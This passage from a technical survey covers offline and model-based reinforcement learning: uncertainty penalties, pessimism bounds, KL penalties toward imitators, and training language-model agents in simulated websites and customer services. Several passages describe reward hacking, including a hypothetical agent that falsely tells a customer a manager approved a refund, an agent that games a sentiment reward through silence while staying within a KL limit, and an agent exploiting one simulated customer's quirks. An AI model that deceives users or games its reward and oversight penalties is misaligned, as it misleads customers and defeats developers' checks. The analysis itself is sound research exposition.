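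Each of these intervals covers a single prediction, but a policy's value depends on a sequence of predictions. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) construct intervals for a policy's total reward, including when another policy produced the data. Their guarantee also weakens with errors in the estimated weights and in the model of future rewards. They tested the method on synthetic problems and small benchmarks such as Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill.

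## Using uncertainty to limit what the agent learns

Developers who know where the learner is likely to be wrong still have to account for it in training. They can subtract the uncertainty from the reward or give doubtful generated data less influence. They can also avoid training the value function on generated data, or cap how often the agent departs from the behaviour policy. These last two methods don't need a numerical estimate of uncertainty.

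### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, trained an agent in a learned simulator on a penalized reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

The penalized reward is r − λu, where r is the predicted reward, u is the uncertainty of the simulator's prediction and λ is the penalty weight. Suppose the simulator predicts a reward of 5 for an unfamiliar treatment, with an uncertainty of 0.8, and λ = 5. The penalized reward is 5 − 5 × 0.8 = 1. A familiar treatment with a predicted reward of 2 and almost no uncertainty has a penalized reward of nearly 2, so the agent prefers it if both treatments lead to equally good states.

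The formula comes from a lower bound on what a policy earns in the real environment. Let G(s, a) be the average real value of the next states the simulator predicts, minus that of the next states that would really follow. Yu and colleagues show that these gaps, added up along a simulated rollout, account for the whole difference between the simulated total reward, Ĵ, and the real one, J:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ · E[ Σ γᵗ G(sₜ, aₜ) ]

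Nobody can calculate G, because it depends on the real values, but one can limit its size. If u is at least the share of probability that the simulator misplaces, and c is the largest possible difference in value between two states, then G cannot exceed c · u. Assuming the worst at every step gives

J(π) ≥ E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − γ · c · u(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

With λ = γ · c, the right-hand side is the total penalized reward. An agent that maximizes it therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for its real reward.

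This proof usually requires a weight too large to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, c can be 100, so λ is 99. A simulator that might misplace 1% of the probability then incurs a penalty of 0.99, almost the highest reward possible in one step. Yu and colleagues instead let the user choose λ. For u, they used the largest noise predicted by any simulator in an ensemble, which isn't guaranteed to cover the error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual measure as disagreement among the simulators. The choice of measure matters when outcomes are random, because a penalty on predicted noise also discourages a well-studied treatment if patients respond to it differently.

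Yu and colleagues tested the penalty on two tasks that differed from the recorded behaviour. A simulated robot had to jump even though its recorded data contained only running, and a four-legged robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees.

| Task | Best recorded episode | Simulator without penalty | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping | 1,809 | 2,971 | 4,017 |
| Running at an angle | 2,312 | 14 | 2,531 |

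The penalty did worse on a log that contained expert behaviour. On Hopper's medium-expert dataset, MOPO scored 23.7, compared with 56.0 without the penalty and 111.9 for plain imitation. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to match an expert whose behaviour is in the data. Not all such penalties have this problem, since MOBILE reached expert level on the same Hopper dataset. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applied MOPO's penalty to offline training for physical robots, using a training method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

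A large enough false reward can outweigh the penalty. If the simulator wrongly predicted a reward of 50 for the unfamiliar treatment, the agent would still credit it with 46. MOReL, a method from the same year, avoids this by ending the rollout when uncertainty exceeds a threshold. But a fixed threshold also stops an agent that could have passed through a few uncertain states and returned to familiar ones.

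### Setting the weight without real trials

In the treatment example, the agent chooses the unfamiliar treatment if the weight is below 3.75. With a weight of 3, that treatment is worth 5 − 2.4 = 2.6. Yu and colleagues advise a larger weight if u underestimates the simulator's error and a smaller one if u overestimates it. No single weight works if the size of the underestimate depends on the length of the rollout, as it did in the simulator that Singh tested.

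Ni and colleagues added uncertainty penalties of different weights to NEUBAY, their long-rollout method. They divided the uncertainty by its average over the log, so a weight of 1 subtracts one unit of reward when uncertainty is average. The table gives average scores.

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL datasets (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
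| Walking and running, NeoRL datasets (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Results on individual datasets differ widely from these averages. On Hopper's medium dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, while heavy penalties clearly reduced the score on six of eight datasets of poor behaviour. The comparison is also biased towards using no penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings without one.

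A developer who cannot run real trials has less to go on, but can take three precautions:

1. Divide the uncertainty by its average over the log, as Ni and colleagues did, so that experts can judge what a given weight means.
2. Compare the uncertainty with real errors on held-out trajectories, and raise the weight if the errors are larger than it implies.
3. Train policies with several weights and find the weight at which each important recommendation changes.

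If the recommended action changes as the weights vary within their plausible range, the log does not contain enough evidence to choose between the actions. A person can then decide, or the agent can fall back on the familiar action.

### What pessimism guarantees

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) explains why rarely tried actions mislead an agent that picks the highest estimate. Suppose one treatment has 100 records and a true average reward of 1, while 20 others have one record each and a true average of 0. Individual rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 20 single results will be 1.87 on average, so the agent picks one of the worse treatments about 97% of the time. If it first subtracts three standard errors from each estimate, the estimate for the treatment with 100 records falls by 0.3 and the others fall by 3, and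 the agent picks a worse treatment only about 0.2% of the time.

Their algorithm extends this to sequences of decisions. It works backwards from the last step, estimates the Bellman target for each state and action, and subtracts an uncertainty, Γ(s, a), before choosing the best action. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, Γ is no smaller than the error in the estimated target for every state, action and step. Jin and colleagues prove that, with at least this probability, the learned policy's shortfall from the best policy is at most

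2 · E_best[ Σ Γ(sₕ, aₕ) ]

The sum runs over the steps h, and the average is over the states and actions the best policy would encounter in the real environment. If Γ is 0.05 at each of 18 decisions on that path, the learned policy loses at most 1.8.

The uncertainty of all other actions drops out of the bound. A single decision shows why:

- The chosen action is really worth at least its penalized estimate, because the penalty covers any overestimate.
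- The penalized estimate of the best action is at most 2Γ below its true value, with one Γ for the error and another for the penalty.
- The agent chose the action with the highest penalized estimate, so the chosen action's estimate is at least as high as the best action's.

The chosen action's value is therefore at least the best action's value minus 2Γ, where Γ is the uncertainty of the best action alone. An agent can learn a good policy from a log that omits every harmful dose, as long as the log covers the good doses in the states they lead to.

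The same reasoning applies to any policy, not just the best one. Yu and colleagues prove a similar result for MOPO, showing that the trained policy's return is at least that of any other policy minus twice the other policy's total penalty. The behaviour policy's penalty should be small because the simulator learned from its data. A well-calibrated penalty should therefore produce a policy that is not much worse than the doctors' practice, even if the log does not cover anything better.

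The theorem requires Γ to be at least as large as the error for all states and actions at once, which most uncertainty measures don't guarantee. A measure that ranks errors correctly can still underestimate them, and a conformal interval guarantees coverage only on average. A huge Γ would meet the requirement but make the bound useless. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews tighter estimates that use the variance of outcomes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a simple estimate that depends only on the count is about 18/√100 = 1.8 for a task with 18 steps and 100 records of an action. If the reward plus the next state's value has a standard deviation of 2, the variance-based estimate is about 2/√100 = 0.2.

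Jin and colleagues also assume that recorded outcomes depend only on the recorded state and action, in the same way as in the real environment. Hidden reasons for the doctors' choices break this assumption, and so does generated data. If a developer added 9,999 simulated records to the single real record of a rare dose, a count-based estimate of uncertainty would shrink a hundredfold without data from any additional patients.

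### Trying the action that the log lacks

If the log contains only poor actions, Γ is large along every good path and the theorem's guarantee is weak. Ni and colleagues use their two-armed slot machine to show how pessimism can fail in this case. The known arm pays out half the time, and the log contains no pulls of the other arm. The simulators' predictions differ far more for the unknown arm, so a heavy enough penalty makes the agent pull the known arm forever, even if the unknown arm always pays out.

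Their alternative is *Bayesian*, which here means training the agent to do well on average over all the models that fit the log. The unknown arm is better than the known one in only some of these models. The agent remembers its own pulls and their results, so it can learn to try the unknown arm for a while and then keep whichever arm does better. Suppose it has 100 pulls and uses 10 for the trial, and the known arm wins half the time. If the unknown arm wins 10% of the time, the agent loses 4 wins on average by trying it. If the unknown arm wins 90% of the time and the agent stays with it, the agent gains 40 on average. In Ni and colleagues' tests, the Bayesian agent did slightly worse than the pessimistic one when the unknown arm was the worse arm, but much better when it was the better arm.

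The result depends on the models' assumptions about the unknown arm, because the log contains no evidence about it. Another ensemble could fit the log equally well and make the trial look pointless.

A trial on a slot machine is also unusually harmless. A bad pull loses at most one win, the result is immediate, and the player who takes the risk also benefits from what it reveals. An untested dose can kill a sepsis patient, its effect may take days to appear, and most of the benefit goes to later patients. Trying an unknown action is reasonable when its worst outcome is tolerable, its result will be visible soon, and enough similar decisions remain for the knowledge gained to make up for the possible loss. If other people bear the risk, they and those responsible for their safety should decide whether to run the trial, and a developer should not leave that decision to the average reward over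 an ensemble.

### Giving doubtful data less weight

Li and Chen (2026), in *Puzzle it Out*, leave the predicted rewards unchanged and reduce how often training uses doubtful transitions. Their method trains teams of cooperating agents. It draws each generated transition with a probability proportional to

exp( clip(C − u) )

where C is a constant and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and C. If C is 2, a transition with an uncertainty of 0.5 is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as one with an uncertainty of 1.5. The most doubtful transitions still have a weight of 1, compared with 7.4 for those with no uncertainty, so training never excludes them entirely.

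In three simulated robot tasks, Li and Chen compared this weighting with a penalty on the reward.

| Robot | Reward penalty | Weighted sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,133 | 1,302 |
| Ant | 1,245 | 1,436 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,539 | 2,805 |

They attribute the difference to poor reward predictions, because a penalty adds to the error when the simulator has already predicted too low a reward. The evidence comes only from medium-quality datasets, and the margins of error for Hopper overlap.

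Giving uncertain transitions less weight slows the learning of a wrong reward but doesn't lower that reward, as a penalty would. Suppose all the training data for an unfamiliar treatment come from a simulator that wrongly predicts a reward of 5. If training rarely draws these transitions, the value function will learn the 5 more slowly, but it will still learn it because no other data contradict it. Discarding the transitions leaves the network to extrapolate the treatment's value. Both approaches therefore work best with a method that also lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, such as the multi-agent version of CQL that Li and Chen used.

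The right amount of generated data can also change during training. Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSample*, trained a real robot arm online and added trajectories from a video simulator. The simulator started from real camera images and predicted the results of slightly altered versions of the robot's recorded actions. Two rules controlled how the value function used them:

- *Scheduling* sets the amount of generated data according to the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are. The share starts low and rises to at most 30% as the policy settles on particular actions.
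- *Selection* balances generated successes and failures, so that together they do not push the value estimates too far up or down.

Success rates averaged 82% over five tasks, compared with 56% for the same kind of training without generated data, and the average number of training steps fell from 56,000 to 23,000. The researchers then removed the rules in a task that required inserting a block into a matching hole.

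| Version | Success rate | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules | 95% | 10,000 |
| Without scheduling | 61% | 18,000 |
| Without selection | 76% | 12,000 |
| Without either rule | 86% | 32,000 |
| No generated data | 63% | 40,000 |

The version without either rule beat both versions that kept one, but it also trained for much longer, so the table doesn't show how much each rule contributes. Xue and colleagues call the scheduling "uncertainty-guided", but entropy measures how random the policy's choice of actions is, not the simulator's error. A policy can settle on an action that works only in a faulty simulator. Here the robot kept practising in the real world, which could expose such a mistake. An offline agent, however, would get more generated data just as its policy settled on the wrong action.

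### Keeping generated data away from the value function

False transitions do the most damage when bootstrapping spreads their errors to other states. de Freitas, Ziakas and Russo (2026), in *Generating Critic-Guided Synthetic Experience in Latent World Models*, prevent this by training the value function, also called the critic, only on logged data. Their method, CGSE, then freezes it and improves the policy in four steps:

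1. The original policy proposes 32 actions for a state.
2. A small adjustment moves each action in the direction that raises its estimated value, with a two-step look ahead in the simulator.
3. The simulator predicts the next state for the best action, and the method stores the result.
4. The policy learns to imitate a mixture of logged and generated actions.

In three simulated tasks with a robot arm, the average success rate rose from 48.2% to 51.6%. When the policy imitated generated actions that the value function had not helped to choose, the rate was 42.2%. In a version where generated transitions also updated the value function, the rate was 30.7% and varied greatly between runs. This version also used different rewards and a different policy update, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of freezing the value function.

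The simulator added little. On one task, CGSE succeeded 90.9% of the time and a version that adjusted actions without a simulator succeeded 89.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from moving actions towards higher estimated values. These adjustments can also fail, because the value function is frozen, so its errors about actions outside the log are not corrected. CGSE limits this risk by keeping the adjustments small.

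Whether to train the value function on generated data depends on how accurate the generator is. Training on MoCoDA's generated data worked well for Pitis and colleagues, who had given the simulator a correct mask. In de Freitas and colleagues' block-moving task, a single simulator step, which covers five video frames, had an average error of 3.4, while two states were typically only about 7.4 apart. The predicted states were therefore a poor basis for value estimates.

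### Limiting the number of departures

A penalty discourages unfamiliar actions but doesn't limit how many the agent takes. Liu, Chaudhari and Fakoor (2023), in *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL*, set such a limit directly. Their agent follows the behaviour policy except at no more than B decisions per episode. The value function takes the number of remaining departures, b, as an extra input, and its target when b is above zero is

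r + γ · max[ Q(s′, b, a_log), max Q(s′, b − 1, a′) ]

The first option follows the recorded action and saves the departure for later. The second departs now by taking the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose a sepsis agent has one departure left. If changing the dose now is worth 7, and following the doctors now while saving the departure is worth 8, the agent follows the doctors. Once b reaches zero, the target uses only recorded actions, so at most B steps in any chain of estimates can take a maximum over unrecorded actions.

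Liu and colleagues tested budgets of 1, 10 and 50 departures on simulated robots whose episodes last up to 1,000 steps. On nine walking and running datasets, a single well-chosen departure did about as well as some established methods that may depart at every step. With a budget of 10, the average score was 82.9, compared with 79.2 for CQL, although two methods that use a learned simulator scored 83.7 and 87.6. Departing at random moments gave worse results, so planning when to depart matters. The strong result for one departure also suggests that imitation scores well on these benchmarks.

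A budget is easier to discuss with experts than a penalty weight. A hospital can decide whether a program may depart from usual practice at two of 18 decisions, and the program can enforce that limit exactly. But a budget counts departures regardless of their danger, and a single wrong dose can kill. The agent also uses its budget where the estimated gain is largest, which may be where the value function overestimates most. After a departure, the patient may reach a state in which no recorded doctor ever acted, so imitating the doctors is unreliable there too.

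### Separate limits for safety

A penalized reward combines harm and benefit in one number, so a large enough benefit can outweigh any risk. Suppose a driving agent loses 100 points for a collision. If it takes a shortcut with a 1% risk of collision, it loses 1 point on average, so it will take the shortcut if the time saved is worth 3 points. Developers who don't want the agent to make this trade can set a separate limit on the risk.

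Uncertainty has to count against the action here too, so it is added to the predicted risk. Suppose the limit is 2%, and the model predicts a collision risk of 1% with an uncertainty of 3 percentage points. The action is within the limit at its mean estimate but exceeds it at its upper estimate of 4%. Jin and colleagues' condition on Γ supports this use because it limits errors in both directions. If the condition holds for a model of harm, adding Γ to the estimate gives a cautious value for the harm, just as subtracting Γ does for a benefit.

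The risk limit should apply to the whole episode. If each of 18 decisions carries an independent 2% risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 30%. The agent therefore needs a value function for future harm, which is prone to the same extrapolation errors as a value function for reward. An agent that searches for actions with low predicted risk will tend to find ones whose risk the model underestimates.

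Showing that a rare harm is unlikely enough also takes a lot of data. If none of 150 comparable recorded cases ended in a collision, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk is still about 2%. To bring it down to 0.01%, a developer would need about 30,000 such cases without a collision. In some states, no action will have a low enough upper limit, so the developer has to decide in advance what the agent does then, such as stopping or handing control to a person.

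### Whether staying close to an imitator is safe

A safety limit covers only the harms that someone thought to measure. To guard against other harms, developers often train a model to imitate trusted people and then penalize the agent for departing from that model. This is standard in training language models. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's behaviour from the imitator's. If the imitator gives a behaviour probability p, an agent that always behaves that way has a divergence of −log p.

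*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent that stays close to an imitator may not stay close to the people being imitated. Suppose those people would never take a certain action, but the imitator cannot rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that always takes that action has a divergence of only 6.9 from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the people.

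Their theorem concerns an idealized imitator that assigns a probability to every computable explanation of its data, with higher probabilities for simpler ones. One explanation is that people behave as recorded until some event that has never happened before, and afterwards do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. The records cannot rule this out because they do not include the event. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, this explanation is about a millionth as probable as the same one without the switch. After the event, an agent can then maximize its reward indefinitely while its total divergence from the imitator remains at most about 14 nats. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

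Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward measured how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and served as the imitator. The experiment capped the agent's total divergence from the imitator at 10 in one version and 20 in the other.

With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages, because further silence was then a likely continuation and added little. With a limit of 10, the agent did the same less consistently. That limit allows behaviour to which the imitator assigns a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real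 teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. A language model that compared the conversations chose the original Mixtral's over those of the agent with a limit of 20 in 89% of cases.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge three limits. The theorem shows that a policy with high reward and low divergence exists, but not that training will find it. It also assumes an imitator that nobody could build. Finally, silence was a simple behavior in the experiment, but its simplicity did not come from maximizing reward, so the experiment leaves one step of the theoretical argument untested.

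An earlier defence of the penalty treats it as a form of Bayesian inference. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under such a penalty gives each behaviour x a probability proportional to

π₀(x) · exp( r(x) )

where π₀ is the imitator and r is the reward, scaled by the strength of the penalty. The imitator acts as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. This explains why the agent keeps some of the imitator's variety instead of always choosing the behaviour with the highest reward. But it does not remove Cohen and colleagues' concern. If the imitator gives a bad behaviour a probability of 1 in 22,000, a scaled reward advantage of 10 is enough to make it about as likely as all the others together.

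Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation distance instead of Kullback–Leibler divergence would be worse. Even with a perfect imitator, a 1% limit would let the agent give almost 1% probability to something the trusted people would never do. The Kullback–Leibler divergence would be infinite in that case.

They propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps all the sufficiently plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns it. When the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the imitator gives it 0, so the agent may not take it. If the true model is among those kept, any limit on the agent's divergence from this imitator is at least as strict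 as the same limit on its divergence from the people themselves.

Nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues did not test an approximation. An ensemble could stand in for the set of plausible models, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because all its members may share the same mistake. The agent also needs people available to answer its requests, although in theory these become rare. An agent limited to what people might have done will also miss some better solutions.

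## Training language-model agents in simulated environments

In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the agent practised with a simulated student whose replies came from a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers now train agents for websites, office software and customer service in a similar way. The language model simulates the website, tool or customer, so the agent can make thousands of attempts without using a real system.

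### A language model in place of a website

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey text world models, their term for simulators for language-model agents. In one kind, a language model predicts the text the agent will see next, such as a web page, the output of a program or a customer's reply. In the other, a language model writes code for the environment, and running this code produces each response.

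With the first kind, a training attempt runs as follows:

1. The agent receives a task, such as buying a black desk lamp for under $40, and a text description of the current page.
2. It outputs an action, such as a search or a click.
3. The simulator receives the action together with the task, the history of the attempt and usually a description of the available tools. It outputs the next page.
4. These steps repeat until the agent finishes or reaches a limit.
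5. The simulator, or a separate check, gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* why developers train agents in simulated environments. Some actions on a real website, such as deleting an item, are irreversible, and few sites can be reliably reset to their starting state. Even with WebArena, a set of working copies of websites built for testing agents, the researchers could run only four sessions at a time and had to restart the servers by hand.

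### Learning from whole attempts

The studies in this section train their agents with *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest Q. After a batch of attempts, the update moves the agent's parameters in the direction

average of [ Â(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that raises it fastest. Â is the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

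A common method, proximal policy optimization or PPO, uses a value function V(s) to estimate what was expected. It builds the advantage from terms of the form r + γV(s′) − V(s), so it bootstraps, and errors in V affect the updates. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, has no value function. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

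If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every action in a successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and every action in a failed one has an advantage of −0.58. The calculation doesn't estimate future reward, so there is no bootstrapping error. There are also no edge-of-reach states, because each attempt runs to its end. But the simulator has to stay accurate for the whole task.

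An agent trained with GRPO can still exploit a simulator's errors, because all its rewards come from the simulator. Suppose an airline never refunds a certain ticket, and in one of eight attempts the agent falsely states that a manager has approved the refund. If the simulator accepts this and gives that attempt a reward of 1 and the others 0, the attempt's advantage is 2.65. GRPO gives rarer successes larger advantages, so this is more than either would get if two attempts succeeded. The agent learns to repeat the false statement, which the airline's real system would reject. Unlike Q-learning, GRPO learns only from actions the agent has tried in the simulator, so a fault has no effect until an attempt encounters it. But the theorem that almost every imperfect simulator is exploitable still applies, because it concerns how the simulator ranks policies, regardless of the training method.

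### DreamGym

DreamGym, the system Chen and colleagues built, has three parts. The first is the simulator, which they call an experience model. They made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on recorded transitions. For each transition, a stronger language model wrote an explanation of why the action led to the next state. The experience model learned to output an explanation and then the next state. It works with simplified text, so a shop page is a list of products and buttons instead of the page's code.

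The second part is retrieval. Before each prediction, DreamGym looks up stored steps whose state and action resemble the current ones and adds them to the simulator's input. The store starts with real trajectories, and DreamGym adds generated ones during training.

The third part generates new tasks by varying existing ones. It favours tasks on which the agent's rewards vary most, which are the ones it completes about half the time. With GRPO, the agent learns nothing from tasks it always or never completes, because every advantage is zero. But rewards also vary when the simulator judges a task inconsistently, so the generator may produce more tasks like that.

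Chen and colleagues tested DreamGym on WebShop (a simulated online shop), ALFWorld (text-based household tasks) and WebArena. They trained agents in three ways: in the benchmark's own environment, in DreamGym alone, and in DreamGym and then briefly in the benchmark's environment. The table gives percentage success rates for agents based on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Benchmark and method | Real environment, 80,000 transitions | DreamGym only | DreamGym, then 5,000 real transitions |
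|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, GRPO | 65.0 | 63.9 | 75.0 |
| WebShop, PPO | 64.2 | 58.1 | 63.9 |
| ALFWorld, GRPO | 70.9 | 66.3 | 75.9 |
| ALFWorld, PPO | 72.9 | 70.8 | 73.3 |
| WebArena, GRPO | 6.1 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| WebArena, PPO | 4.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |

Chen and colleagues also trained two other language models. Across all three models, training in DreamGym alone gave lower scores than training in the real environments in 10 of 12 comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld. The average gap over all 12 was 3.7 points. It was 3.1 points with GRPO and 4.3 with PPO, a difference too small to show whether PPO's value estimates did any harm. Adding 5,000 real transitions to DreamGym training raised scores above those from real-environment training in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

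On WebArena, DreamGym did better than real training in every comparison. Success rates above 30% appear in the study's text, but its results table gives 9.1% to 14.5% for DreamGym and 4.8% to 7.3% for real training. The conditions for real training were also unusually poor. It was limited to four sessions, some attempts failed to run properly, and WebArena's own check misjudged some tasks. The comparison therefore shows that a simulator can be more useful than a real environment that is slow and unreliable, as real environments often are.

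The study lists DreamGym's training as using no real data, and the transfer runs as using 5,000 transitions. These figures exclude the trajectories used to train the simulator: 3,600 for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena. At about 10 steps each, that is roughly 36,000 to 52,000 transitions. The transfer runs therefore depended on roughly 41,000 to 57,000 real transitions in total, still below 80,000 but well above 5,000. Part of this data was already available as public demonstrations, so it was easier to obtain than new trials.

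Removing any of the main components lowered the success rate:

| Version | WebShop | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 63.9% | 13.3% |
| Without the store of past experience | 59.2% | 9.7% |
| Without explanations before predictions | 55.8% | 7.3% |
| Without new tasks | 57.3% | 7.3% |

The smallest drop on the WebArena test amounts to only six of its 165 tasks. The researchers also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, grade 100 trajectories. The simulator's replies were less consistent without the history of the attempt, and they contained more factual errors without explanations. These grades measure whether a reply is believable, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with the real site's responses.

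Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much a policy improves in the real environment. The bound is the estimated gain in the simulator, minus a penalty for the size of the policy update, minus twice a looser version of the simulation lemma's bound. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.9, which suits tasks of about 10 steps, the last term is already 3.6 for a simulator that predicts rewards perfectly but misplaces 1% of the probability. The agents in these experiments could earn at most 1 per attempt, so the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement, and the evidence for DreamGym is its test results.

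### When simulated training beat real training

In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) present Simia-RL, a method that uses OpenAI's o4-mini as the simulator without any further training. The model's input contains the tool descriptions, the format of the tools' replies, the history of the attempt and one example trajectory. When an attempt ends, o4-mini also labels it a success or failure.

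The researchers tested their approach on OfficeBench, where agents carry out tasks in applications such as email, calendars and spreadsheets. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter language model already trained on synthetic examples. They trained it further with GRPO on tasks that need one application, then tested it on tasks that need two or three.

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
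|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| After training in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| After training in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The two environments gave the agent different information. When an action failed, the real environment returned a short fixed message. The simulator explained the cause, for example that a proposed meeting overlapped with a lunch break, so the agent could correct its plan. The model behind the simulator, o4-mini, was also much better at office tasks than the agent, scoring 86.3% and 70.9% on these tests. Its explanations may have taught the agent things that the real environment's messages never include. The source of the reward may also have differed, since o4-mini judged the simulated attempts and Li and colleagues describe the settings of the real run in less detail.

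The result is therefore good evidence that informative feedback helps, but weak evidence that a simulated environment is better than a real one. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding the simulator's explanations to the real environment's error messages, or by limiting the simulator to the real environment's fixed messages. Simulated training's lead is also small. Most of the published scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 51 or 55, which would make the lead about two tasks in one test and three in the other.

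On τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents, reinforcement learning in the simulator raised one model's average score from 49.3 to 51.0 and another's from 40.1 to 42.8. Li and colleagues did not compare this with training in the real environment, because the benchmark itself uses a language model to play the customer.

### Learning the habits of one simulated customer

A simulated customer can distort training even if the rest of the environment is exact. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents that act on a real database, with only the customer simulated. The reward depends on whether the final database matches the correct one, so a convincing conversation alone is not rewarded.

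To test how much the customer matters, the researchers trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter agent. Both versions trained with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, but at different *temperatures*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The customer phrased its requests in much the same way each time at 0.1 and varied its wording more at 1.0. The researchers then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, once with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and once with GPT-4.1, which had not been used to train either agent.

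The agent trained with the predictable simulated customer learned faster and earned higher rewards in training. Its scores stayed high throughout when it was tested with the same customer model. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, the agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, while its training reward stayed high. The agent trained with the varied customer earned lower rewards in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's.

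Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first agent had learned phrases that drew extra hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek-V3.2. The scores are consistent with this, but the specific habits can't be identified from them. The agent also performed worse with one other language model. The study included no human customers, so it is unknown how either agent would perform with people.

The finding also bears on the same study's main result, that Zeng and colleagues' best agent succeeded on 79.5% of τ²-Bench tasks, up from 40.7% for the model it started from. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in that test, as it had in training. Training at a temperature of 1.0 should have limited the problem, but confirming this would require a test with a different customer model.

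### How often simulators get the state wrong

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured simulator errors directly, using 400 single steps from 167 environments that run as ordinary code, such as a fund-management system and a login service. For each step, a language model received the complete state, the agent's action and the code of the tool it used. The model had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored state. Running the code gave the correct answers.

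The table groups the results by how many changes the action made. The middle columns are for GLM-5, which predicted replies best overall, and the last column gives the range across all seven models.

| Changes to the state | GLM-5, reply correct | GLM-5, state correct | All models, state correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 100% | 99–100% |
| 1 | 96% | 64% | 36–72% |
| 2 | 92% | 24% | 8–28% |
| 3 | 90% | 28% | 24–36% |
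| 4 | 86% | 22% | 6–30% |
| 5 | 90% | 2% | 0–4% |
| 6 | 60% | 4% | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 70% | 28% | 4–28% |

The models predicted the new state correctly in only 10% to 23% of all steps that changed the state. The partial recovery at the bottom comes from repetitive actions, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

An agent cannot see most of these errors, because the reply is often right even when the state is wrong. For example, checking a one-time password should have changed five stored values. Six of the seven models gave the correct reply, but none got all five values right. The models also invented obstacles, as when DeepSeek-V3.2 returned an "already complete" error for a task that the input listed as in progress.

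The scoring was strict, and some errors would do little harm in training. Between 23% and 28% of the failures on steps with three or more changes involved values that exist only when the code runs, such as the exact time. A timestamp that is off by a few seconds seldom affects what an agent should do next. The models also answered without extended reasoning in these tests, and DreamGym's results suggest that reasoning before a prediction helps. Accuracy also depends on the environment. The survey by Li and colleagues cites simulators that, after training on trajectories from text games such as ALFWorld, predicted about 99% of single steps in those games correctly. A game with a few fixed rules is much easier to predict than a business database in which one action has several side effects.

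### How errors build up during an attempt

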